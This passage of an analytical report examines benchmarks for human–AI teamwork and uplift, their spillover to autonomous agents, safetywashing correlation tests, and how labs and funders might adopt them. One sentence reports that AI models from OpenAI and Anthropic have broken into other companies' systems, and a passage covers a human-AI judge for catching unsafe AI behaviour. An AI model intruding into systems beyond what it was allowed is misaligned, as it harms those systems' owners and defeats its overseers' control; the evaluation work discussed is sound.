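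Another risk is that records of people working with an AI could help train agents to work alone. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to publish annotated logs of these sessions and build shared "Human–AI Interaction Gyms" for running tests. Both would help labs train better partners. But a log in which the bookkeeper explains that a second payment was a deposit could also teach an agent to look for deposits itself. Researchers and labs already train on similar material. Suh and colleagues trained their simulator on real chatbot conversations, and the Qwen team used exchanges with a simulated user. Neither set of data came from a teamwork benchmark, so these cases make such reuse plausible but don't show it happening.

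Finally, a benchmark full of tasks that models fail can attract labs to those tasks. OpenAI examined its performance on ARC-AGI-3 after ARC Prize published an analysis of models that scored below 1 percent. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure teamwork, but CentaurEval could have the same effect because Luo and colleagues kept only task templates that leading models almost always failed. Ofir Press wanted SWE-bench to steer research towards autonomous systems. A group with the opposite aim could accidentally do the same by publishing a list of tasks agents can't yet do.

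CentaurEval's results indicate which kinds of human help would be easy to automate. In one condition, a researcher stepped in only when Claude Sonnet 4 hit a procedural failure and gave no help with the problem itself. The model's solutions passed an average of 30 percent of tests, up from 19 percent when it worked alone. When participants worked with the model freely, the average was 50 percent. About a third of the improvement over the AI alone could therefore have come from keeping the agent running, which developers can learn to do with software. The comparison is rough because the participants worked on different versions of the tasks.

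### How much spillover would be too much?

Suppose that each point a lab gains on an augmentation score also brings s points of autonomy. Suppose too that a point of augmentation is worth 1 to society and a point of autonomy costs 1.5. The net value of one more point of augmentation is then

1 − 1.5s

A small push towards augmentation helps only if s is below 2/3. Each point of augmentation does 0.55 of good at s = 0.3 but 0.35 of harm at s = 0.9, even though people get more help from the AI.

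Nobody appears to have measured s, and many people would disagree with setting the harm at 1.5. Agrawal and colleagues argue that automation can raise the pay of workers who lacked a skill, and workers want AI to take over many of their tasks. Anyone who thinks more autonomy is good on balance would count the spillover as a bonus. Someone who fears losing control of autonomous systems might set the harm at 10, and then even s = 0.1 would cancel the benefit.

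The incentive model of Haupt and colleagues shows where s comes from. Its table of improvability, M, has an entry for each pair of test items, and the entry is large when the same activity improves both. If autonomy is item 1 and augmentation is item 2, a little more weight on augmentation alone raises augmentation in proportion to M₂₂ and autonomy in proportion to M₁₂, so

s = M₁₂/M₂₂

In the earlier two-item example, each item had its own activity, so M₁₂ and s were both zero. If M₁₂ were 0.5 and M₂₂ were 1, s would be 0.5.

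The spillover can also be negative if the same engineers and computers work on both items, because more effort on one then makes effort on the other more expensive. In the model, this makes the off-diagonal entries of the cost table C positive. If those entries are 0.3, the diagonal entries are 1, and each activity improves only its own item, then s is −0.3. Each point of augmentation would then be worth 1.45, because it would also slow the work on agents. This is plausible for a lab that is short of computing power, but a lab that can pay for the extra work with new money would not have to take anything away from its agents.

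### Is the score just measuring a better model?

AI safety researchers have faced a similar problem. If a safety benchmark mostly measures general ability, a lab can build a more capable model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for this problem.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with more spread-out scores didn't count for more. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differ most. This sum, which is a model's capabilities score, captured about 71 percent of the variation among the chat models.

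The last step is to rank the models by capabilities score and by safety benchmark score, then calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 0.4 low. For comparison, the ability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average.

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with ability. MT-Bench, which scores conversations by what people are likely to prefer, had a correlation of 0.79, and Chatbot Arena 0.62. Three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, had correlations between −0.28 and −0.43.

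A small group could run the same test on an augmentation score. For n models with no ties, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for general ability. If they rank 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 for uplift, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8. If they rank 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 for how well users do later without the AI, the squared differences add up to 14 and the correlation is 0.3.

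With a correlation of 0.8, a lab could present almost any stronger model as better for people, and the group's benchmark would give labs another reason to build it. The group's effort might also be wasted. Ren and colleagues point out that a property closely tied to ability will probably improve in later models anyway, so researchers may do more good elsewhere.

Uplift would probably correlate strongly with how well a model performs alone. In *ChatBench* (2025), a model's accuracy answering questions alone in free text was, on average, within about 10 percentage points of users' accuracy with that model. A large gap between two models could still shrink when people used them. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of whether AI helped people was whether the person or the AI did better alone. People with an AI beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger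 of the two, but not when the person was.

Support for a user's agency may be more distinct from general capability. Sturgeon and colleagues report that the six behaviours in HumanAgencyBench do not seem to increase consistently as models become more capable. The modest correlation between solo and advising scores in CentaurBench also supports this.

### What the correlation can't settle

The test needs many models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared several safety benchmarks for agents. With seven models, recognising harmless behaviour on one benchmark seemed to trade off against refusing harmful tasks on another (correlation −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When seven of the 18 models were drawn at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

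Testing many models with human participants is expensive. With 400 bookkeepers per model at $15 each, testing 25 models would cost $150,000. A group could use simulated users instead, but would then learn only whether the simulated score is distinct from ability.

A low correlation can also come from noise. Suppose the true correlation between augmentation and ability is 0.8, but only a quarter of the variance in the augmentation score reflects real differences between models. Even if the ability score were perfectly precise, the group would observe a correlation of about 0.8 × √0.25 = 0.4. If a lower correlation counted as better, a score made of random numbers would do better still, because its expected correlation with ability is zero. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation does not show whether a benchmark is good.

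A test's format matters too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks using 53 models and found that some correlated more strongly with benchmarks in the same format than with those intended to measure the same thing. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the ranking of models by accuracy was closer to their ranking on reasoning tests than to their ranking on other bias tests. Yet *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) had included BBQ among nine "safetywashing-proof" benchmarks taken from Ren and colleagues' data. The discrepancy may arise because BBQ yields more than one score, so a group should test the exact score it expects labs to quote.

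Most importantly, the correlation and s are different quantities. Among children, height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age, but teaching a child new words doesn't make her taller. In the same way, larger models may be better at both helping people and working alone, even if training a model to help people adds nothing to its autonomy.

To estimate s, researchers could train some copies of an open model to help users, train other copies on ordinary conversations for just as long, and test all of them alone. If training on helping raised the augmentation score by 10 points more than ordinary training did, and the solo score by 3 points more, s would be 0.3 on those scales. Wu and colleagues' CollabLLM would be a convenient starting point. This experiment would measure the effect of shared abilities, but not whether a lab moves staff away from agents or whether hard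 tasks attract its attention.

### The chess objection

After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player could use a computer. People called these human-computer teams centaurs, and centaur evaluations have the same name. In 2005 two amateurs with three computers won a tournament that also included grandmasters using computers. But chess programs kept improving, and someone who overrules a top program today is more likely to make its move worse than better. If the same happens in other kinds of work, a test of human-AI teams will be useful for only a few years, though agents will keep any abilities it helped them gain.

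CentaurEval is open to this objection, as Luo and colleagues accept. They did not test GPT-5 or OpenAI's o3, and no one seems to have published a rerun with newer models, so it is unclear how many tasks still need a person.

It would be surprising if all of them did. Frontier models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, though some of the gain may have come from faulty tasks. Anyone could check CentaurEval cheaply with the 450-task toolkit. The toolkit is therefore needed to tell whether the benchmark still measures teamwork, but it is also the part most likely to become a leaderboard for agents.

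Chess also suits machines unusually well because the board shows everything a player needs to know and the rules define winning. The bookkeeper's model has no record of a deposit that she agreed by phone, and a medical model lacks a patient's symptoms until the patient describes them. Companies can reduce the advantage this gives people by recording more of what their workers know, but they can't observe a customer's preferences directly.

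People still learn from chess programs. A program that no longer needs a human partner can be an excellent coach, and a player can check whether it helped by playing without it. The chess objection is therefore strong against a benchmark that rewards human-AI pairs for beating the AI alone, but much weaker against a measure of what people can do after they stop using the AI.

### How much would one more benchmark add?

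Labs already have plenty of tasks for training agents. Qwen's team alone made about 800,000, compared with CentaurEval's 450. Much of any spillover would therefore have happened without the benchmark. If s is 0.9 but labs would soon have made four-fifths of those gains anyway, the benchmark adds only 0.18 points of autonomy for each point of augmentation. Each point of augmentation would then have a net value of 0.73 instead of −0.35.

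One objection to this reply is that a benchmark with too little influence to speed up agents may also have too little to improve how AI helps people. The reply holds only where labs have plenty of what agents need but lack what partners need. Labs do seem to have plenty of coding tasks with automatic tests and little evidence about what users learn. The reply is weaker for detailed records of skilled people correcting an AI. John Yang envied Cognition and Cursor for having such records, so publishing similar ones could give labs new training data.

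Scores for AI alone can also warn people of danger. OpenAI treated unaided software engineering as a sign of risk from autonomous models, and a sudden rise in CentaurEval's solo scores would warn programmers that models can do such work without them. Kulveit and colleagues add that many safety tests already measure people together with AI, such as tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate that risk. These are good reasons to measure AI both alone and with people, but a warning requires only a score, not a public set of tasks that labs can train on.

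Some qualities that make a model a good partner are of little use to an autonomous agent. An agent that closes the accounts alone gains nothing from improving the bookkeeper's skills, and training a model to give her hints instead of answers might even make it slower at finishing work. But an agent benefits from admitting uncertainty, because it can then recheck the step it is unsure about. A measure of how much skill people retain should therefore do less to speed up autonomous agents than a measure of how well the model communicates, though nobody has shown this by experiment.

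### Designing a measure with less spillover

A group could build a control for ability into the score. Ren and colleagues recommend this because researchers tend to drop voluntary rules about how to use a benchmark. For example, early work on how models cope with corrupted inputs used measures that controlled for ability, but later work gradually moved away from them.

Ren and colleagues illustrate the alternative with the Brier score, a measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Across chat models, the score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the square root of the calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

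A team score can be taken apart in a similar way. If a is the share of tasks the AI gets right alone, k is the share of its correct answers that the person keeps, and f is the share of its mistakes that the person fixes, then

team score = ak + (1 − a)f

In the bookkeeping example, a was 0.6, k was 0.8 and f was 0.175, so the team score was 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.175 = 0.55. If a new model raises a to 0.8 while k and f stay the same, the team score rises to 0.675 even though teamwork hasn't improved. Scoring k and f instead would give the lab no credit for that increase.

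However, such a score is expensive to measure for accurate models because they make few mistakes. If a model gets 95 of 100 tasks right, only the other five can be used to estimate f. The group would need many more participants or would have to plant errors, which makes the test less realistic. A lab could also raise f by making its model's mistakes easier to spot. That would help the bookkeeper, unless the lab did it by adding obvious mistakes.

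Testing people later without the AI avoids this problem and probably has the least spillover. But it requires a control group and participants who come back after weeks or months. The lab may release its next model before the results are ready.

The choice of tasks also matters. A group could use tasks that models already do well alone but people with AI do badly, rather than problems that no model can solve. One example is naming a relevant condition in the medical study by Bean and colleagues. The models alone had little room to improve on it, so an agent leaderboard based on it would show little progress. But labs may care less about a test that doesn't show off new abilities, and a model that learns to ask patients better questions would also make a better autonomous doctor.

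A group could also let the AI comment on a person's work but not produce any of it. Kulveit and colleagues cite Chen and Chan's study of creative work, in which such feedback brought the quality of non-experts' work closer to that of experts, while having the model write the content made experts' work worse. The restriction would make the sessions less useful for training an agent to do the whole job. It would also prevent the person and the AI from dividing the work, and Vaccaro and colleagues associate that division with larger gains.

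Human judges would make the score harder to train on, because a lab can't ask a maintainer to review every attempt during training. But human judges are slow and expensive, and they disagree. In METR's study, for example, maintainers rejected some fixes that their own projects had merged.

Keeping the tasks, logs and scoring program private would limit their reuse in training, but outsiders could not check the results, and other small groups would lose the shared tools that Kulveit and colleagues want. The solo scores are harder to hide. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab would publish them with the other scores. Even if a group published only the team score and the gain over the AI alone, anyone could subtract the gain from the team score to get the AI's own score. The group could instead publish k and f without the team score. Copying would still show up as an f close to zero, but the public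 would lose the warning that a solo score provides.

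## What would it take for labs to adopt a measure of augmentation?

OpenAI published a benchmark called LifeVal on 2 November 2026, after using it inside the company for a year. The AI does the tasks by itself, so LifeVal has more in common with SWE-bench than with a centaur evaluation. OpenAI's *LifeVal* nevertheless describes the benchmark as measuring "how well AI helps people complete everyday tasks", which sounds like a measure of augmentation.

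### A benchmark for everyday life

To choose the tasks, OpenAI started from surveys of how people spend their time, then asked 3,995 people what they would most like a personal assistant to do. About 100 users wrote tasks, the personal details they would give an assistant, and rubrics for judging the result, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. They had to show that they knew what a right answer looked like. Someone who proposed a financial planning task, for example, needed several years' experience working with a financial adviser.

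The resulting 169 tasks include choosing a kindergarten after a move, filling in benefit applications and planning meals for a parent with diabetes. According to a summary for Korean developers, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), the model attempts each task several times, and OpenAI averages the rewards for each task, then averages across the tasks with equal weight. GPT-5.2 scored 49.3 percent, GPT-5.6 scored 80.0 and GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6.

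The last difference is too small to mean much. If the tasks were pass-or-fail, a score near 80 percent on 169 tasks would have a standard error of about three points from the choice of tasks alone, though the error in comparing two models is smaller when both attempt the same tasks. OpenAI has not released an error range, the full set of tasks or the scoring code, as *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* from the Chinese technology site IT之家 points out, so nobody outside the company can check whether the difference is real.

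People helped choose the tasks and set the standard, but the Korean summary describes LifeVal as a test of handling tasks in a person's place. It has no score for the parent working alone, so a parent who would have found the same kindergarten in twenty minutes counts as much as one who would have given up. Many people will be glad to hand over a benefit application, but a lab that raises its LifeVal score has built a better substitute for the parent's effort and may not have made her better at choosing a school.

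In its announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI ने लॉन्च किया LifeVal* (2026), OpenAI says it used LifeVal to "measure and improve" its models. Over the same period, it trained them to use browsers, computers and connections to other services. It is unclear from these accounts whether OpenAI trained on LifeVal's own tasks, or which decisions the scores changed. The 31-point rise since GPT-5.2 could come from work aimed at LifeVal or from general improvements in agents.

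LifeVal shows that a lab will ask thousands of people what help they want and use the answers to guide its work for a year. An outside group could add the missing comparison by having parents do the kindergarten task with and without a model.

### Why cheap tests spread

The benchmarks that labs have adopted have practical advantages over existing measures of augmentation. In the table, "Arena" refers to the former LMArena, and the maths trial is the one with Turkish high school students.

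| | SWE-bench Verified | Arena | HumanAgencyBench | CentaurEval | Maths trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per run | Computing | Computing; visitors vote for free | Computing for 3,000 messages and their marking | Up to 180 hours of programmers' time | Practice and an exam for nearly 1,000 students |
| Speed | Hours | Days | Hours | Two sessions each, plus recruitment | Several sessions, plus recruitment |
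| Headline number | Tasks solved | Rating | Six separate scores | Pass rates with and without AI | Exam result against a control group |
| Room to improve | Large in 2024, little by 2026 | No fixed ceiling | Large on asking questions | Large with the models tested | Large for the ordinary chatbot |
| Repeatability | Same tasks, but the scaffold matters | New votes all the time | Same messages, marked by a model | New participants for each model | New students for each model |
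| Commercial value | High, since labs sell coding agents | High, since users return to answers they like | Unclear | High for employers of programmers | High for schools, less for a general chatbot |

HumanAgencyBench comes closest to SWE-bench on cost and speed, but nobody has shown that models with higher scores give people more agency. The maths trial has the best evidence about what people learned but is among the hardest to repeat. A small group would need to make a trial like this cheaper or show that an automatic test predicts its result.

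OpenAI solved part of this problem for GDPval, its benchmark of 1,320 professional tasks from 44 occupations. In the original method, experts compare two pieces of work and explain in writing which they prefer. OpenAI has released 220 of the tasks and an automatic grading service that anyone can use, so outsiders can get a score without hiring experts. But a test of augmentation also needs human participants, who are much harder to replace than graders.

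Arena shows that tests with real people can be fast. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November 2026. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that in the table for the week ending 15 November, the model had 4,273 votes and led with a rating of 1526, give or take 10. Another Google model was four points behind. Under the Elo formula used in chess, a four-point lead means voters would prefer the leader in 50.6 percent of direct comparisons, which is practically a tie.

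Votes are easy to collect because visitors bring their own questions and need only a moment to judge the answers. To measure augmentation, a site would have to keep its visitors until it could check what they had learned. A group could, for example, set up a free practice site for bookkeeping exams, where each visitor gets help from a randomly chosen model on one question and then answers a similar question alone. People would come for the practice, so the group wouldn't have to pay them. The main danger is that a model might cause weaker students to leave before the second question, which would make it seem more effective at teaching than it was.

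The subject a benchmark covers also matters. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released a benchmark called GDPx in November. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain that they chose the benchmark's 11 domains, including chip design, finance and software engineering, by where they expect frontier models to have the most impact. They deliberately left out government and real estate. They think many tasks already can't justify the price of the best models. If labs agree, a small group would do better to start with a test for programmers or financial analysts than one for bookkeepers.

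### What labs reported in autumn 2026

Press accounts of three launches give some idea of what labs choose to report.

- For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, mentions Terminal-Bench and Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour in roughly 2,000 scenarios.
- For GPT-6 Astra, also in September, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the ARC-AGI-3 score and the praise from ARC Prize's president.
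- For Claude Fable 5.2 in November, TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives results on FrontierSWE v2, OSWorld 2.1, Humanity's Last Exam and AutomationBench.

None of the three accounts includes an outside score for a person and an AI working together. That is weak evidence that labs have not adopted one, because journalists report only a few figures from a launch. A system card, the long document in which a lab reports a model's tests, could contain a team score that no journalist mentioned. Google's Gemini 4 launches would need the same check.

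OpenAI's Astra launch also included a testimonial from Niko Grupen of Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. He praised the model for separating documents from established records and for pointing out unsupported assumptions. Lawyers would value both, but a testimonial can't show how much better they work with Astra. OpenAI clearly wants to tell customers that its model is useful to professionals, so a trial that measured the benefit would fit naturally in a launch post if the result was good.

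Labs sometimes publish comparisons they lose. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead on AutomationBench, by 53.9 to 51.4 percent. Once customers expect a score, leaving it out may look worse than coming second. Customers don't yet expect a score on a new measure, so a lab that does badly on it can leave out the result.

A new measure could also fill a gap in existing benchmarks. *What are people actually doing with AI* (University of Sydney, 2025) argued that companies optimise for what is easy to benchmark. It found no major benchmark for reviewing work, although this was one of the most common uses of AI. A person who asks for a review has done the work herself, so a test of reviewing would come close to measuring augmentation. The gap also suggests that even an ability popular with users won't get onto a leaderboard unless somebody finds an easy way to score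 it.

### A first trial with programmers

Kulveit and colleagues propose a GitHub trial with four conditions: developers alone, developers with an AI in real time, developers with an AI asynchronously, and the AI alone. Programming suits a first trial because the results are fairly objective, the work leaves detailed records, and there are many developers of varying skill to recruit.

The trial would measure four things. Performance covers how many issues the developers resolve, how well tests cover the new code, and whether reviewers accept it. Efficiency is how long the developers take to reach a solution. Trust calibration is how often they accept or override the AI's suggestions, and how often those decisions are right. Skill is how well they solve a separate set of problems without AI before and after the session.

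The Django login fault from SWE-bench shows how these measures fit together. Suppose the AI proposes a fix that handles a missing username but omits the password. A developer who adds the password has correctly overridden the AI, and one who accepts the fix unchanged has trusted it too much. Both then repair a new fault without AI. If developers who used AI improve less from their earlier unaided test to this one than those who worked without it, the AI may have saved them time but given them less practice.

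A group would need new issues for this, since models have memorised some of the old ones. Kulveit and colleagues also want to measure early on how skilled each participant is at working with AI. Random assignment balances that skill between large groups, but the average can still rise over the years. A model tested in 2028 could show a larger uplift than one tested in 2026 only because developers had become better at using AI.

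A reduced version could compare one new model with one older model, using 400 developers for each. That is enough to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points. At two hours per person, the trial would take 1,600 hours of developers' time. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of software developers and testers at about $63 an hour in 2024, so the wages would be about $101,000. Experienced maintainers cost more. METR paid the developers in its 2025 trial $150 an hour, and at that rate the reduced version would cost $240,000.

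The full design has three groups. If each has 400 people and the two skill tests add an hour per person, wages at the median rate rise to about $227,000. The research group would also pay for recruitment, software and reviewers. Kulveit and colleagues expect shared testing platforms to lower these costs. They also point to clinical trials, where specialised companies now recruit participants quickly for a fee.

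A frontier lab could easily pay for such a trial. The reduced version could use up a university team's budget for a year and yield one comparison between two models.

### Slow trials and fast releases

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 major models between 7 October and 18 November 2026, bringing their total for the year to 44, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). OpenAI released 14 of the 44, or about one every three weeks. Testing all 44 with 400 developers each would take 17,600 people and $2.2 million in wages.

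Time is as much of a problem as money. A research team that recruits 100 developers a week needs eight weeks to fill two groups of 400, before any analysis. Epoch AI found that a model leads its capabilities index for a median of only about seven weeks. By the time the trial ends, the lab will probably have a newer model to advertise, and customers will care less about the old one.

A group could recruit a panel of developers in advance and start testing on the day a model is released. It could also ask for the kind of early access ARC Prize had to o3. But ARC Prize's test needs only computing, while a test of augmentation also needs people. A lab that gives 400 strangers an unreleased model risks leaks, and it may not want to wait several weeks for the results.

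Testing something that outlasts a single model would help. A lab can use the maths trial's finding about teachers' hints in its next model, but few people would now care about a ranking of two old chatbots. Slow trials are therefore better suited to comparing ways of helping people than to updating a leaderboard. Such comparisons would lack the publicity that made SWE-bench effective, because they don't rank companies.

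### Indexes, buyers and governments

A small group might reach several labs at once by getting its benchmark added to an index they already cite. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* says both Anthropic and Google cite the index. Claude Fable 5.2 took first place in November with 65 points. If such an index gave a tenth of its weight to augmentation, a model 10 points ahead on that part would gain one point overall. Labs would then have a reason to care about augmentation even if they never mentioned it in a launch post.

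However, an index has to rank new models quickly, so its publisher would almost certainly want an automatic test. The test would have to rely on a simulated user, which introduces errors, or check for behaviours that are assumed to help people but may not. A flawed measure could do more harm in a popular index than on its own little-known leaderboard, because more developers would try to improve their scores on it.

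Companies that buy AI could also ask for evidence of augmentation, but at present they are advised to measure other things. OpenAI's *a scorecard for the ai age* encourages businesses to look at completed work and the cost of each successful task. In its example, ChatGPT gathers data, reconciles spreadsheets and rebuilds slides for a finance team, so that people have more time to decide what to do next. This could well be augmentation, but the number of finished forecasts would be the same if the team stopped checking them. Constellation Research's *Why CxOs, enterprises need to follow OpenAI’s GDPval LLM benchmark* advises executives that GDPval is useful if they are considering AI as a replacement for human labour.

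Employers have a good reason to want a high team score, because they sell what the team produces. They have less reason to pay for skills that employees keep, since an employee can take those skills to a competitor. Schools, teaching hospitals and professional training bodies have more reason to, because they are supposed to produce skill. If a large school system bought only tutoring software that had improved students' results on exams taken without AI, a lab would need a trial to win the contract. Such buyers may be a better first audience for a measure of learning than the labs.

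Government testing is another route, and governments are already interested in uplift. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry knowledge that people could use for good or harm. Scale AI developed it with a US government centre for AI standards. The government chose the subject, and Scale kept the questions private so that models could not learn them. Models answered about 50 percent of the questions correctly on average, and the best model answered about 67 percent.

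Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a language model. But DualChem, as FedScoop describes it, scores the answers of about 30 models and involves no novices. A correct answer gives novices no uplift if they could have found it in a textbook, or if they can't carry out the procedure it describes. DualChem may be a good test of what models know and when they refuse to answer. It also shows anyone who hopes governments will adopt a measure of augmentation that an official "uplift" test can end up with no human participants.

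### Who pays

Snorkel AI, which sells training data to AI developers, launched a $3 million grant programme for open benchmarks in February 2026. It offers money, engineering help and data from experts. Snorkel AI (2026) lists six projects it has supported, including a new version of OSWorld, two tests in the Terminal-Bench series and *Agents' Last Exam*, which has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 industries. All six test agents, and one measures whether an agent improves as it works through a series of tasks, but none is described as measuring whether a person improves.

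Benchmarks supported by these grants can appear in labs' launch tables. Snorkel announced its support for OSWorld 2.0 in July, and Anthropic reported a score on OSWorld 2.1 in November. The programme received hundreds of applications, and it is unknown whether any proposed a test of people working with AI. Its rules do not seem to exclude such a test, since the money is for datasets, benchmarks and research on evaluation. Applications are still open. The full $3 million would pay the wages for almost 30 of the reduced developer trials.

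Philanthropic money is also available. Rishub Jain and Joshua Jacob, who both worked at Google, have raised $6.5 million for a nonprofit called Sampura Research, with another $4.2 million pledged. NDTV Profit reports that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, is supporting its first 18 months. Jain first asked for a small grant to cover research expenses, but Coefficient Giving encouraged him to propose something more ambitious.

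Sampura plans to build a "judge" that combines people and AI to catch unsafe behaviour by AI models. For example, the AI might ask a person for help when it is unsure. A public leaderboard would compare this judge with AI-only judges and human reviewers, so it would score the person, the AI and the pair, as a centaur evaluation should. Labs also have a practical reason to pay attention, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into other companies' systems and both labs want better ways to catch such behaviour.

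The result may disappoint people who hope to keep humans involved. In a 2024 study by Jain and colleagues at DeepMind, adding human oversight gave only a modest advantage over AI alone, and Jain and Jacob accept that AI may be the best judge of AI. Their leaderboard also measures how much people add to an AI's work. Uplift is how much an AI adds to a person's work, so a lab could do well on the leaderboard without helping any bookkeeper.

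Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, objects to general benchmarks of this kind. She points out that regulators approve a drug for a particular illness, dose and type of patient, and she wants AI evaluations to be equally specific. This makes sense for augmentation, since uplift varies widely between people and tasks, but it conflicts with the labs' preference for one headline number. A group could compromise by reporting a single number for a single job, such as how many more faults a junior developer finds when using a given model.

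### The FrontierMath dispute

A small group that can't get a grant might ask a lab to pay for its trials. Epoch AI had a similar arrangement with OpenAI, which commissioned the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch damaged trust in the benchmark by not mentioning this when it introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. It acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper on 20 December, the same day OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2 percent.

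In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Some might have refused to take part if they had known. Critics also worried that OpenAI's access to most of the problems and solutions gave it an unfair advantage.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set to check the results. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed OpenAI's score was legitimate, but that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April scored about 10 percent when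 Epoch tested it. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, since the December result came from a different version of o3 that used more computing power, and Epoch used a different set of problems.

Leaked answers are less of a problem for a trial with human participants, because a model can't memorise how a particular developer will react to its advice. Selective publication is a greater danger. A lab that pays for five trials and announces only the best one will mislead customers even if each trial was fair, as Meta's private tests on LMArena showed. The group could guard against this by registering each trial publicly before it starts and keeping the right to publish whatever it finds. It should also tell both participants and readers on the first day who its funder is.

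These terms might put off some labs. Money from several competing labs would make the group less dependent on any one of them, but all of them would benefit from a test that makes AI look helpful. A philanthropic funder avoids that conflict of interest but has its own priorities. Coefficient Giving, for instance, is funding Sampura through its programme on technical AI safety, and a measure of how well bookkeepers learn from a chatbot may not fit that programme.
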